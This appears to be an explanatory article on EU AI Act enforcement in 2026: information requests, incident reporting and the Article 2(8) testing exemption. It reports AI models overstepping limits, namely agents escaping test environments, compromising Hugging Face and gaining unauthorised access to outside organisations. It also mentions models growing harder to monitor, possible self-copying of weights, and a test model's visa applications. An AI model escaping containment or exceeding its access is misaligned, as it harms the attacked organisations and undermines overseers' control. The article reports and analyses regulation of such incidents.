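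The companies that received requests have not necessarily breached the Act. A provider has until August 2027 to publish a summary for a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so some of the companies may have a complete defence. Others may have published a summary that the Office considers too thin, and the Commission would then have to show that it did not meet the Act's requirement to be "sufficiently detailed". The easiest case would be against a company that released a new model after August 2025 and published no summary, because the Commission could prove most of it from the company's website and the model's release date.

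### The two incidents of summer 2026

In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models got out of its test environment and compromised the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Soares reported that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Inside IT covered OpenAI's admission on 22 July and Anthropic's on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start using its powers.

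The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained to Soares at the time that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face attack. But Euractiv reported before the end of August that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. OpenAI was presumably complying with Article 55, which contains the Act's only requirement for model providers to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

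A notification doesn't settle whether the Act covers the incident. A company may report as a precaution, without admitting wrongdoing.

Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Handing over documents voluntarily is useful to the companies because it doesn't concede that the Office had a right to them. The Office's later questions suggest it thought the documents lacked a full count of incidents, a description of their effects in the EU, and an account of what the companies had changed since.

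### The questions of October and November

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the experts discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't escape. In August, Virkkunen had spoken mainly about theft. The two problems overlap because a model that can escape its test environment might also be able to copy its own weights elsewhere.

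Virkkunen also argued that day that existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name any companies there, but Euronews reported the same day that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the two incidents.

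Published accounts differ on when the two companies first received questions. Inside IT presented them as two of the companies that the Commission had previously refused to name, which suggests August. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October. Both accounts could be right if the companies received general questions in August and questions about the incidents later.

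The panel's experts contributed questions of their own after the special meeting. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the two companies about:

- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

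The news site Rapporteur reported in November that the Commission had asked for additional information on these points. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a model can solve hard problems without writing much, they have less to read and may take longer to notice an attempted escape.

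The request for *all* instances probably goes furthest beyond what the companies had volunteered. A company can choose which incidents to describe publicly, but it can be fined for leaving one out of a formal reply. The visa applications from one of Anthropic's test models suggest that there may well be more incidents to report.

The Office asked about effects in the EU because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. If a model had attacked only American companies, the Commission would find it harder to show such a risk, though it could argue that the same model might have attacked European ones. November's open letter on enforcing the rules for frontier AI stated that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was still asking the companies about this.

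### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both incidents happened during testing, and several lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover them. They cite Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Companies must still follow other EU law during these activities.

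The argument is that the Act exempts testing before release, so its duties did not apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their models. There is also a good policy reason for the exemption. Developers need to find out whether a model can hack before they sell it, and a company that risked a fine whenever a test went badly might run fewer tests or keep poorer records of them.

The uncertainty predates the incidents. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the Act's relevance during development and the limits of its research exemption among companies' concerns.

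The Commission has several possible replies, and some are much better than others.

The fact that the test reached the real world is a weak argument against applying the exemption. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on its patients, and neither company planned for its model to attack anyone.

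The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model reaches the market, so a company can't rely on it for testing a model that Europeans could already use. The Commission's guidelines treat all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so even an unreleased version can count as already on the market. If a company released a model in the EU in March 2026, trained it further and tested the new version in July, then under the guidelines it was testing a model that had been on the market for four months.

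A company that uses the same rule to keep the 2027 deadline for one version will struggle to argue that another version from the same run is a new model. The Office can request the company's training records, which contain the relevant facts. A developer that already used the model internally to provide its customer services would have a similar problem.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would have little effect if the exemption covered everything that happens before release. Under the Act, providers are also expected to notify the Commission of some models before release, which would be odd if the Commission had no interest in them until then. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans took a similar view, telling Bloomberg that the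 incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers can reply that the word still has a purpose because a company continues to develop a model after release, and that an express exemption should prevail over an inference from one word in another article. A court could rule for either side.

The Commission's safest route seems to be to use the incident as evidence about the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already have on the EU market. Both companies must protect those models and assess their risks. The same staff and monitoring tools may be responsible for both the released models and the test environment. If so, an escape from that environment is evidence that the protection of released models may be inadequate too. The Commission would still have to show that the weakness affected the released models, but it may not need to bring the tests themselves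 within the Act or win the argument about Article 2(8).

The timing of the incidents may be as much of a problem for the Commission as the exemption. Both took place before the Commission could impose fines, so a fine for the break-ins themselves would probably be retroactive, even if the EU's Court of Justice decided that the Act covered the tests. The Commission would need a breach that continued into August or began later, such as a risk assessment that still left out the possibility of escape.

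The Commission can also use the question about changed practices to find out whether it may have grounds for a fine, just by asking what day the company changed a setting. If the company closed the gap on 25 July, it has a good defence against a fine for anything after that date. If it says September, it has told the Commission that the weakness lasted for at least a month after fines became possible.

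### What the requests have produced so far

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission has received replies from both companies and is assessing them. The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders can judge what the requests added to the Office's position but not the quality of the answers.

The main gain is that the companies answered questions they had not chosen and risked a fine if they misled the Commission. Neither was true of the documents they had handed over voluntarily. Some of the questions came from independent scientists, who may know better than officials what a developer would prefer to leave out. The dispute about Article 2(8) did not stop the companies from replying.

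The replies also bring the Office closer to a compliance test under Article 92. The Office can run one if it finds these formal replies insufficient, which it could not do after finding only the voluntary documents insufficient.

But the replies are still the companies' own account of what happened. The Office could compare them with technical logs, which it can request, and with records from the attacked organisations' own systems. Those records would be especially valuable because the developers don't control them. Article 91 doesn't let the Commission demand them from the attacked organisations, but Hugging Face and the others could provide them voluntarily.

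Voluntary arrangements had already offered something the formal requests did not, which was access to a model. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers began, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen said at the time that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The Office has since used its power to request information, but there is no sign that it has demanded access.

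Outsiders can follow the copyright requests more closely. They can do this without the Commission's help by saving a provider's web page now and checking in a few months whether a summary has appeared or a thin one has become more detailed. An improvement soon after August would not prove that the request caused it.

### Where enforcement stood in December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information". Both statements can be true, since officials can prepare a case before the Commission decides to open it.

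| Power | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Art. 91) | More than 30 companies since 24 August |
| Model evaluation (Art. 92) | None announced |
| Request to change, restrict or withdraw a model (Art. 93) | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None opened; two reportedly in preparation |
| Fine (Art. 101) | None |

Article 92 doesn't oblige the Commission to announce a test, so it could in principle have evaluated another company's model quietly. The spokesperson's use of "only" seems to rule out a quiet evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no consultation on a planned test.

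The Commission is under pressure both to step up enforcement and to go easier on American companies. In October, Uuk noted criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had told Soares that the first three to six months, which end in early February 2027, would probably set the tone for years. US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under its digital competition rules, and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A first AI case against two American companies would invite the same reaction, though the requests to Chinese firms make it harder to argue that the Office is singling out Americans.

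The Commission has opened no formal proceedings in the four months since its AI powers began, which is not slow by its own record. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, almost four months after the largest platforms' duties began. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026, it will have taken only slightly longer.
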